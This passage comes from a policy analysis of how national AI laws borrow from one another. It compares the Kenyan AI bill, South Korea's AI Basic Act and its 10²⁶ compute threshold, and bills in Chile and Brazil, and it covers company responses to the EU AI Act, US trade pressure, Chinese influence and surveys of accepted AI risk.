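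To check how accurately software detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays in Kenya, for example, an assessor would need a large set of X-rays from Kenyan patients with confirmed diagnoses. The set would have to include people with HIV, in whom tuberculosis often looks different. The assessor would also need somewhere to run the tests and enough expertise to notice if the supplier had tuned the software to do well on them. A German assessor could certify the software using German patients' X-rays and miss a fault that appears mainly in Kenya.

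Onunga concludes that Kenya does not yet have enough qualified auditors, testing infrastructure or well-resourced supervisors for this system. The bill avoids part of the problem because it does not require outside approval before sale. A company would assess its own AI system before deployment, and the AI Commissioner's office could audit it later. Onunga lists conformity audits among the duties in section 26, but the text Oraro reproduces puts them in clause 10, among the office's functions.

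This moves the shortage of experts into a single government office. In *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, Onyango (2026) predicts a bottleneck there and a conflict of interest, because a government-appointed Commissioner would assess the government's own systems. Onyango proposes using independent auditors approved by Kenya's existing accreditation service. They would be freer to criticise a ministry, but they would still need the same X-rays.

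Latif also considers the office's funding entirely inadequate. The office would have to audit AI across the whole economy, keep a public register, investigate complaints and run literacy programmes nationwide, and its money would come mainly from parliamentary allocations and donations. Latif points out that Kenya's central bank spends billions of shillings a year on comparable oversight of one sector.

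### The argument in Nairobi

The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October 2026. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, which the article describes as mostly startups adapting open-source tools. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a committee had advised the Senate not to proceed. Even if senators ignored that advice, the bill would still need the National Assembly's approval because it concerns county governments, according to *Kenya* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bowmans.

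Kenyans disagreed most clearly about the maximum fine, which is 5 million shillings, or about $38,000. The committee feared that the penalties would drive local developers out of the market. Onyango calls the fine grossly insufficient for multinationals, and Oraro considers the penalties proportionate. The committee and Onyango can both be right, because a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $38,000 in about two minutes, while a small startup might not earn it in a year.

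The EU Act sets each maximum fine as both a sum and a percentage of turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. The Kenyan drafters copied the EU's tiers but not this way of setting fines, which would have been easy to adapt. Ngugi mentions turnover-based fines and a separate AI Authority in the bill, but neither is in the clauses that Oraro reproduces.

Other critics object to the timing. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, argues that Kenya should have finished a national policy first, and that the bill sets no risk criteria based on how Kenyans already use AI. Onunga supports having a Commissioner but warns that a law could fix institutions in place before the government has settled basic questions such as who owns data.

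The case for legislating now is that companies and public bodies would go on deploying AI without a binding AI law during a complete redraft, which Onyango estimates would take at least 18 to 24 months. Latif gives the example of mobile lenders, which already use algorithms to decide who gets credit and at what price. Kenya's central bank licenses these lenders, but its 2022 regulations do not cover how the algorithms reach their decisions.

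Kenya's Data Protection Act already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with significant effects, but someone who is refused a loan must find out that an algorithm made the decision before using that right. Onyango would therefore amend the bill rather than redraft it, which might take three to six months. One proposed amendment would require AI systems to perform fairly in Kiswahili, English and county languages, a need that a European drafter could easily overlook. But the brief also scores the bill by its alignment with EU, UNESCO, OECD and American texts, which assumes the disputed point that resembling them is a merit.

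Starting with digital finance, healthcare and public services, as Onunga suggests, would answer more of the objections. A short law on automated lending, for example, would need fewer specialists and would not apply to the farming apps.

### South Korea's rule for the most powerful models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI used in fields such as hiring, lending and healthcare, and "high-performance" AI, its term for the most powerful systems. The labelling rules for generative AI largely match the EU's but apply more narrowly, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The Act imposes no criminal penalties on companies, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The maximum fine that Kenya's senators rejected was nearly twice as large, though South Korea is much richer.

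The operator of a high-performance system must manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, as the law firm Cooley explains. The duty depends on three conditions, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* sets out for American exporters:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the system uses state-of-the-art technology;
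- it could have a broad impact on fundamental rights.

A system must meet all three, on Schwab and colleagues' reading.

When South Korea's law took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met all the conditions for coverage. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations can't explain this alone. Brookings estimated that California's law, which uses the same threshold, covers about five to eight companies, and Epoch AI had by then estimated that several American models exceeded it. The ministry must have either thought that these models failed one of the other conditions or declined to rely on outside estimates. It does not appear to have named a covered model since.

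The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since 1 January 2026, so Korean officials' claim that their rule was the world's first legal safety duty for frontier AI is hard to accept. The rule may still prove useful when more powerful models arrive, but some legislators don't want to wait until then. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the government designate models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present Act has no adequate system for managing such models.

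A high threshold also suits Korea's industrial ambitions. A country that is behind in AI may see the American debate about slowing development differently from one that is ahead. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, made this argument in September 2026. Bae wanted Korea to accelerate research while building brakes that work.

South Korea has barely begun to enforce its AI law. For at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone, except in serious cases such as deaths or human-rights violations. Companies still have to comply during this period, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stresses in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, but many are unsure how. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선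 여전*.

The high-impact category is confusing too. In January the government said that no domestic service belonged in it, because the category covered only fully automated systems. Under Lee's broader reading of the ministry's guideline, hiring software that ranks applicants may still belong in the category if a manager simply approves the ranking. In November another lawyer, Kang Ji-won, said that it remained unclear which company bears which duty, and that people harmed by an AI system had few procedures for redress (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

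Korea's treatment of foreign companies is more practical than Kenya's. An AI company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it has at least 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. The representative answers the ministry's questions and handles safety reports. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service. The fine for ignoring these rules is trivial for a large developer, but the ministry at least has a contact in Korea.

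Latif wants Kenya to regulate foreign providers in a similar way, and cites as a precedent a 2020 Kenyan law that introduced a tax on what foreign digital companies earned from Kenyan users, even if they had no office in Kenya. Latif would apply the same principle to AI providers by making them register and hand over technical documents. The analogy has limits, because a tax authority can estimate a company's sales from payment records, but only the developer can supply the results of its safety tests.

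### Where the 10²⁶ threshold came from

President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the 10²⁶ threshold to American policy in October 2023. It required companies training models above the threshold to tell the federal government about the training, their security and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

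California had already adopted the number. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million, and SB 53 later used it without the cost test. Both the order and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations", an unusual phrase that California fairly clearly borrowed from the order.

The origin of South Korea's threshold is harder to trace. The Act left the threshold to a decree, and the ministry put 10²⁶ in its public notice of the draft decree. Neither Cooley nor the International Trade Administration explains where the figure came from, and no published drafting record appears to settle the question. A separate threshold for biological data would have pointed to the American order, but neither account mentions one.

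Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". This remark, the best available clue to where Korea's threshold came from, suggests that officials had looked abroad but doesn't show which country they followed. They might have used the American order, California's bills or both, or they might have started from the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and raised it tenfold to cover fewer models.

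Whatever the source of the 10²⁶ threshold, the reasoning behind it no longer applies. In 2023, 10²⁶ operations was more than the estimated computation of any known model, so the American order would apply only to the next generation. By 2026, that generation had arrived. A government that still wanted to regulate only future models would need a higher threshold, while one that wanted to regulate current frontier models would have no reason to add conditions that exclude them.

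### One model under EU and Korean law

A common rule of thumb puts a model's training computation at six times the number of its parameters, the adjustable values inside it, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵

The total is close to 5 × 10²⁵, five times the EU's threshold and half of Korea's.

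| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵, so the model is above it | 10²⁶, so the model is below it |
| Other conditions | None for the presumption of systemic risk, though the provider can contest it | State-of-the-art technology and broad impact, which no longer matter because the model has failed the first condition |
| First step | Notify the Commission within two weeks | None under the high-performance rule |
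| Safety duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | None under the high-performance rule |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, but not under this rule |

The developer may have other duties in Korea. For example, it must label realistic images that the model generates. A bank that uses the model to decide on loans may also have to follow the high-impact rules.

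If the developer doubled both the parameters and the training data, the computation would quadruple to about 1.9 × 10²⁶. The new model would meet Korea's first condition, but the safety duty would apply only if it also met the others. A dispute between a company and the ministry over the third condition would be about the model's likely effect on society, which is much harder to measure than its computation.

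Koreans may still get a safer model through the Brussels effect, but the high-performance rule would not entitle their ministry to see the European test results or demand more tests, such as tests in Korean.

### Chile and Brazil

President Gabriel Boric's government sent an AI bill to Chile's Congress in May 2024. Chilean experts say the bill is closely modelled on the EU Act and met opposition at public hearings, where Chileans could challenge its European assumptions before it became law. Like the EU Act, it sorts AI systems by risk, and its lowest category is "no evident risk". Companies would classify their own systems and could sell them without prior approval, so the bill avoids the part of the European system that depends most on outside assessors. Chile's new data protection agency would enforce the law. The lower house approved the bill in 2025, but it had not become law by 30 July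 2026.

In 2021 Brazil's lower house passed a short AI bill that consisted mainly of principles. The Senate then asked a committee of jurists for a fuller draft. The committee held hearings and studied foreign laws before reporting in December 2022. Its draft became Bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. The bill then went to the lower house, which had not finished considering it by the end of July 2026.

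Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, but puts more emphasis on the rights of the people they affect. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. If a system significantly affected their interests, they could also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. The EU Act gives individuals much less, mainly the right to complain to a regulator and to have some high-risk decisions explained. Almada and Radu's objection to the EU's product-safety method therefore has less force in Brazil, where Congress could legislate on rights directly and chose to do so.

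The fines also show local influence. They are capped at 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation, the same as in Brazil's 2018 privacy law. Brazilian regulators and companies already know this formula. But the privacy law drew heavily on the GDPR, so some of what now looks Brazilian came from Europe through that law.

Domestic politics also changed the bill. Its supporters took social-media recommendation algorithms off the list of high-risk systems to win enough votes in the Senate. A reader who compared only the final text with the EU Act might mistake this concession for a thoughtful adaptation to Brazilian conditions.

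### Governments that declined the EU model

The CEPA survey found that few countries besides Peru had imitated the EU Act. Several of the governments that chose lighter rules had the means to run a European system. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties for companies. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, and the UK on its existing regulators. Canada proposed a broad AI law, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. A shortage of inspectors is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for rejecting the EU's approach.

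A country that rejects one foreign model may end up borrowing from another. In *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Gichana (2026) criticises the Kenyan bill as too rigid and holds up the United States and the UK as alternatives, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field under the American approach. This advice carries assumptions too. American authorities can rely on voluntary commitments and general laws partly because American courts can reach the developers, their staff and their assets. Kenya would not gain that reach by adopting a lighter law, which is also unlikely to bring a frontier developer to Nairobi.

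### Laws that nobody can enforce

CEPA argues that Peru lacks the oversight to make its AI laws work, and Latif and Onunga have similar doubts about Kenya. The argument is convincing for duties that require technical testing. The Kenyan bill left the measurement of risk to later regulations and, as Onyango notes, set no deadline for them. It also guaranteed no budget for the people who would measure it.

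The criticism is weaker when it singles out developing countries. The EU postponed its own high-risk duties because standards and assessors were not ready, and Korea has suspended most investigations and fines. Kenya's senators have so far declined to pass the law that critics said would be unworkable. The EU and Korea do have the advantage of staff and money to prepare during the delay.

Developing countries can also enforce some rules against powerful companies. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which was scanning people's eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the data. The project needed staff and scanning machines in Kenya, so the authorities could stop it without help from abroad. They could not stop a developer that serves Kenyans from a data centre in Virginia in the same way.

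Partial enforcement may be more dangerous than no enforcement. The Kenyan bill would make it a crime to use someone's likeness in AI-generated content without consent if the content was likely to cause harm, misinformation or defamation. Police could arrest a satirist under this clause without technical expertise, even if the state couldn't audit a bank's credit model. Whether satire was exempt would depend on regulations that nobody has written. The costs could be just as uneven, with Kenyan startups paying for compliance while the foreign developers they depend on had no duties.

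### Limits of the four cases

Someone in each of the four countries borrowed at least partly from a foreign text, so the cases cannot show how common borrowing is. They are more useful for refuting general claims. For example, Kenya's case disproves the claim that a poorer country's legislature will accept a European text without objection, and Brazil's shows that a country can adopt the EU's risk tiers without the EU's limited view of individual rights.

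The four case studies provide almost no evidence about harm. As far as the public record shows, three of the four texts were not in force when the Kenyan committee made its recommendation. Korea's has been in force for less than a year, with most enforcement suspended. Nobody can yet compare how many unfair loan refusals or dangerous failures these laws prevented or caused.

The cases also differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. Korea has a higher income than Kenya, a larger AI industry and a better-funded ministry, and its government wrote the implementing rules, whereas the Kenyan bill came from a single senator. Any of these differences could explain why Korea's bill became law and Kenya's stalled. A fairer test would take two countries with similar incomes and institutions, only one of which had copied a foreign law, and compare them several years after the copied law took effect.

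## Company behaviour and pressure from governments

A foreign rule can affect people in countries that never adopted it, because companies may follow it everywhere. Companies and foreign governments may also press a country to change its own rules. There is less evidence about company behaviour and outside pressure than about the content of laws, and much of it comes from companies describing themselves.

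### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has collected data on how 2,973 companies govern their use of AI. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports the foundation's finding that 47 percent of the companies citing the EU AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation considers this evidence of a Brussels effect, but says the effect "is not yet broad-based".

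The number of companies behind this percentage is small. Only 13 percent of the sample had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those mentioned the Act:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 companies outside the EU, or 3 percent of the sample, cited the Act, and about 34 of them were American. Roughly 92 percent of the 96 seem to be in North America, non-EU Europe and Asia. That leaves about eight companies in the rest of the world, which is little evidence about Africa or Latin America.

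The 47 percent figure also means little unless we know what share of the whole sample was based outside the EU. If 2,400 of the companies were based outside the EU, only 4 percent of them would have cited the Act, compared with 19 percent of those inside it.

Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it binds foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany may be citing the Act because it has to comply. This is the first of Greenleaf's four effects, in which the EU applies its own law to foreigners. Citing the Act for this reason does not show that the company follows it outside the EU.

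A company can also cite the Act, for example by listing it among the frameworks it "monitors", without changing what it does. In the same data, only 12.4 percent of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72 percent conducted no AI impact assessments, according to Thomson Reuters. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the data come from public disclosures and survey answers, so even these figures describe what companies report. Better evidence would be a bank's internal records showing that it began testing its credit model for bias after the Act passed, in Brazil as well as in France.

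Companies may also have ordinary reasons to cite the Act. A compliance department that needs a checklist will probably pick a well-known one. A small supplier may adopt EU terms because a large customer has put them in its contracts, a possibility that CEPA raises.

### Privacy policies that rarely mention it

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified 3,463 changes between versions and found few references to the AI Act.

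This is weak evidence that the Act had no influence, because the study ended in the month the duties for general-purpose models began, and privacy policies are written mainly to comply with privacy law. Tao and colleagues also found that developers sometimes replaced the name of a law with a broader phrase. A company that changed "GDPR" to "applicable data protection laws" would no longer be included in a count of citations, even if it handled data the same way as before.

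Product launches and regulators' actions drove most of the changes to developers' policy documents, so regulators can evidently get developers to rewrite them. Developers also reused one another's clauses with small edits. If Anthropic and OpenAI have similar policies, one may have copied the other, or both may have responded to the same regulator.

### One model, several sets of paperwork

OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which shows that a developer can easily vary a document by market. In an April 2026 essay, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, Joel Christoph argues that AI rules in general work this way. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can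 sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists.

Iradukunda had taken the opposite view in October 2025, in a post for the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. Iradukunda argued that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures all apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

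The two disagree less than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. The dispute is therefore about what the Code requires, and the Code leaves developers considerable choice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data among the possible safety measures. That would affect every market, as would other changes in training, but the Code also accepts output filters and limits on access, which a developer can apply in only one region. The developer chooses which measures to combine and, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out, sets the level of risk they must meet.

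Iradukunda's argument holds for safety measures that developers build in during training, but not for the Code as a whole.

### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 names, still including those five, along with Anthropic, Mistral AI and Cohere. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

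Most of the American companies that sell access to frontier models have therefore signed the Code. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all released models whose weights anyone can download, have not. Meta publicly refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes, but the Commission would struggle to enforce it against a developer with no European office. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that open-source developers outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for ignoring it. This limits the Code's reach in poorer countries, where a free model that runs on local computers is especially attractive.

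Signing the Code is better evidence of EU influence than citing it, because the Commission can ask signatories to show that they have kept their commitments. But companies may have signed because the Code asked for little that was new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily, and found precedents for most of its safety measures. If the drafters took a practice from American companies, its use in Kenya is not an effect of EU law.

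OpenAI's own account is also ambiguous about the EU's influence. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety practices aligned with the Code. Measuring the EU's influence would require knowing which of those practices OpenAI would have dropped, or never started, without the Code.

The Commission may learn how developers behave under the Act from the questions it put to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Uuk reports that it asked about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. The answers would be the best record yet of developers' behaviour under the Act, but the public may never see them. An open letter that Uuk describes warns that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urges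 the EU to learn to verify those declarations.

### Releases delayed or altered for Europe

Developers have treated Europe differently several times:

- In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator. It returned with an age check for Italian users and a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data.
- Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions.
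- The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld the versions that process images from people living in the EU and companies based there.

The Brussels Times describes the same response to the EU's platform laws, with some American companies redesigning only their European services.

These cases support Christoph's view that companies can divide their markets, though the companies did so differently from how Christoph describes. They changed when a product was available, who could use it, or which controls applied to it. No company in the three cases announced that it had trained a second model for Europe. This fits Iradukunda's point about the cost of separate models, but Meta's licence shows that a developer can also withhold a model, even from a market as large as the EU.

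The disputes with OpenAI and Google were about privacy, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an order under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules.

Standard records of safety tests would also help dependent states. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a summary of each test that covers the version tested, how much access the testers had, which methods they used and which hazards they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the test was good enough without repeating it. Developers might agree because preparing one summary would be cheaper than preparing several. Christoph wants the international network of AI safety institutes to agree on the contents. Kenya already belongs to that network, but it would still need permission to see the results and staff able to judge them.

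### What American industry asked of Korea

South Korea published its draft decree for comment in September 2025, and the responses are an unusually clear record of lobbying. CCIA, a Washington trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked the ministry to drop the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and assess models by their capabilities instead. It conceded that the duties attached to the threshold were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily. But it objected that the threshold would mostly affect American companies and could therefore breach Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States.

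CCIA's example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to models the threshold would cover. By the usual rule of thumb, with DeepSeek's published figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the training computation was:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a thirtieth of Korea's threshold, so CCIA was right that the model would not be covered. It would also fall below the EU's threshold. But Korea's threshold does not mention nationality, and a Korean company that trained a large enough model would face the same test. The example does more to show that computation is a poor measure of danger than to show that Korea was discriminating.

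In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, also recommended dropping the compute threshold. It proposed that Korea's AI safety institute test models after deployment and publish the results. It also wanted to remove the revenue and user thresholds that decide which foreign companies must appoint a Korean representative, and to require one only from companies that offer a high-impact system. Under that rule, Korea could lose its local contact at a frontier developer whose general-purpose model was not classed as high-impact.

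CCIA's other requests would have moved responsibility away from developers. It argued that duties to label AI products and manage the risks of high-impact systems should fall on the deployer, the company that puts AI into a service, because a foreign developer often cannot see how customers use its model. The argument is reasonable for a label on a bank's chatbot, but less convincing for a fault that the model acquired in training, which the bank can neither see nor repair. For a dependent state, putting the duty on deployers usually means putting it on local companies instead of foreign ones.

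CCIA also wanted Korea to accept compliance with foreign disclosure rules that the minister judged comparable, which would save companies from writing the same notice twice. But if a foreign legislature later weakened a rule Korea had accepted, Koreans would get weaker protection unless the ministry noticed and withdrew its acceptance.

The final decree kept the threshold. CCIA had asked for enforcement to be delayed by at least six months and preferably a year, and the ministry gave companies at least a year. Korean start-ups also wanted more time, so the delay doesn't prove American influence.

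### Clauses in US trade agreements

Governments can apply pressure that a trade association can't. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Because the demand and the threat were both public, the case meets Simmons and colleagues' standard of evidence for coercion. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or platform rules he considered discriminatory, though neither this threat nor the Canadian dispute was about frontier AI safety.

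The written commitments from that year are milder, and their wording matters.

| Text | What the partner agreed to | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–EU joint statement, August 2025 | To address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a commitment both sides made | No named AI rule, and the text does not define "unjustified" |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement, signed October 2025 | To refrain from discriminating against US digital services, and to consult before signing digital trade agreements that threaten "essential U.S. interests" | Discrimination, and to some extent Malaysia's freedom to make agreements with others |
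| US–Korea joint fact sheet, November 2025 | That US companies will not suffer discrimination or face "unnecessary barriers" in digital laws | Discrimination, and possibly rules that treat every company alike |

A government bound by a ban on discrimination can still regulate frontier AI. Malaysia, for example, could require every developer, whether American, Chinese or Malaysian, to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The United States might still complain that the rule affected only American companies in practice, as CCIA did about Korea, but Malaysia could answer that it chose the rule for safety and applied it to everyone.

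The phrase "unnecessary barriers" gives the US government more grounds to object. It could call a 72-hour reporting duty unnecessary if developers already reported to California, even if the duty treated all companies equally. The Korean fact sheet is a political commitment that no court interprets, so the outcome of an objection would depend largely on what else the two governments were negotiating. The fact sheet gives network fees and platform rules as examples but does not mention the AI Basic Act, which took effect two months later with its compute threshold unchanged.

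Claims of American pressure on the EU are harder to verify. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) attributes the delay of the EU's high-risk rules partly to pressure from Washington but gives no documentary evidence. Unfinished standards are enough to explain the delay, and it did not extend to the frontier rules, which matter more to American developers.

The EU also promotes its own approach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and that the EU backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by twenty other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. A small state may welcome such a body because the state would gain information that it has no power to demand from developers itself.

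### American AI packages

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government chooses which to support and can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

The order's stated wider aim is for American "standards, and governance models" to be adopted worldwide along with the technology. It directs US officials to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulatory conditions and to study foreign rules that might hold back American products. It does not make sales conditional on a buyer's AI law. To show that the programme spreads American rules, someone would have to find a buyer that changed its law while negotiating a package.

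The closest example is the May 2025 agreement on advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, including protections against the diversion of American technology. The UAE thus agreed to change its rules in exchange for access to the chips. But those rules are about keeping American chips out of third countries and have little to do with whether a model is safe for people in the UAE.

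AI packages appeal to many buyers because a country without data centres gets working technology, finance and maintenance from one supplier, and may get better security than it could arrange itself. But a health ministry that ran its hospitals on an American package would hesitate to suspend the model after an accident, even if its law allowed it to.

### The Chinese channel

Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz coined the term "Beijing effect" in a 2021 article on China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad. They argued that China influences how other countries govern data mainly by supplying them with infrastructure, such as cables, data centres and surveillance systems. Governments often buy it willingly because they want development and like China's insistence that each state should control data within its borders. Their main case study is Pakistan. Unlike the Brussels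 effect, the Beijing effect does not require Chinese law to reach the recipient country.

A country that buys foreign infrastructure does not necessarily adopt the supplier country's rules. Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza with Chinese finance, but Kenya's privacy law follows the GDPR and its AI bill took its risk tiers from the EU. Kenya appears to have bought the data centre because it needed one and China would lend the money.

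Open-weight models can spread Chinese judgments more directly, because developers may train a model to follow Chinese content rules before releasing it. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but one would expect this result from models built under China's rules. Users can change this behaviour by retraining the model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original had avoided. A ministry that downloaded the original would get the Chinese judgments without any change in its own law.

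In its AI diplomacy, China makes few demands about other countries' laws. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 emphasises national sovereignty, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 United Nations resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. A government may support these efforts only because it wants training and cheaper technology.

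There is little evidence that recipient states adopt Chinese AI rules. The AI law that Vietnam passed in December 2025 sorts systems by risk, as the EU's does, even though Vietnam is a one-party state like China and critics have compared its 2018 cybersecurity law with China's 2017 law. A foreign statute that copied China's question-bank test for forbidden content would be much stronger evidence of Chinese influence than a contract with Huawei.

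## Surveys of how much AI risk people in different countries accept

A country that copies another's risk threshold may allow more or less risk than its own people would accept. Critics of borrowed AI laws tend to assume that nations differ in how much risk they would accept. Pollsters have surveyed well over 100,000 people about AI since late 2024, but they have rarely asked how large a chance of disaster people would accept.

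### Benefit, worry, trust and accepted risk

Polls about AI cover at least four attitudes: how much benefit people expect, how worried they are, whether they trust the regulator, and how large a chance of a stated harm they would accept. These attitudes can vary independently. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 83 percent expected a wide range of benefits, but only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

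Some survey questions combine several attitudes into one scale. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society. Someone who expected AI to bring both a cure for malaria and a serious chance of disaster might choose 4, and so might someone who expected it to change very little.

A legal threshold depends on the fourth attitude, accepted risk. Worry is a poor substitute, because the risk a person accepts also depends on what they get in return. In a simple model:

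highest acceptable chance of disaster = value of the benefits ÷ cost of the disaster

Suppose two people both regard a disaster as equivalent to losing $500,000. One expects $500 worth of benefits from AI and would accept up to a 0.1% chance of the disaster. The other expects only $50, because most of the profits go abroad, and would accept up to 0.01%. Two equally worried people could therefore want limits that differ by a factor of ten, although many people don't reason this way about catastrophes and would refuse any trade.

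Trust also matters, because the source laws leave part of the judgment about risk to others. SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be but lets developers decide how much risk of one is acceptable. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Australians could therefore accept every number in SB 53 and still object to letting developers make that decision.

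### What the largest polls found

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate samples of 5,023 and 3,605 Americans. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asked how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives percentages for ten of the countries and combines "a lot of trust" with "some trust".

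| Country | Heard nothing about AI | More concerned than excited | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5 | 50 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| France | 8 | 35 | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Germany | 4 | 29 | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Greece | 17 | 47 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
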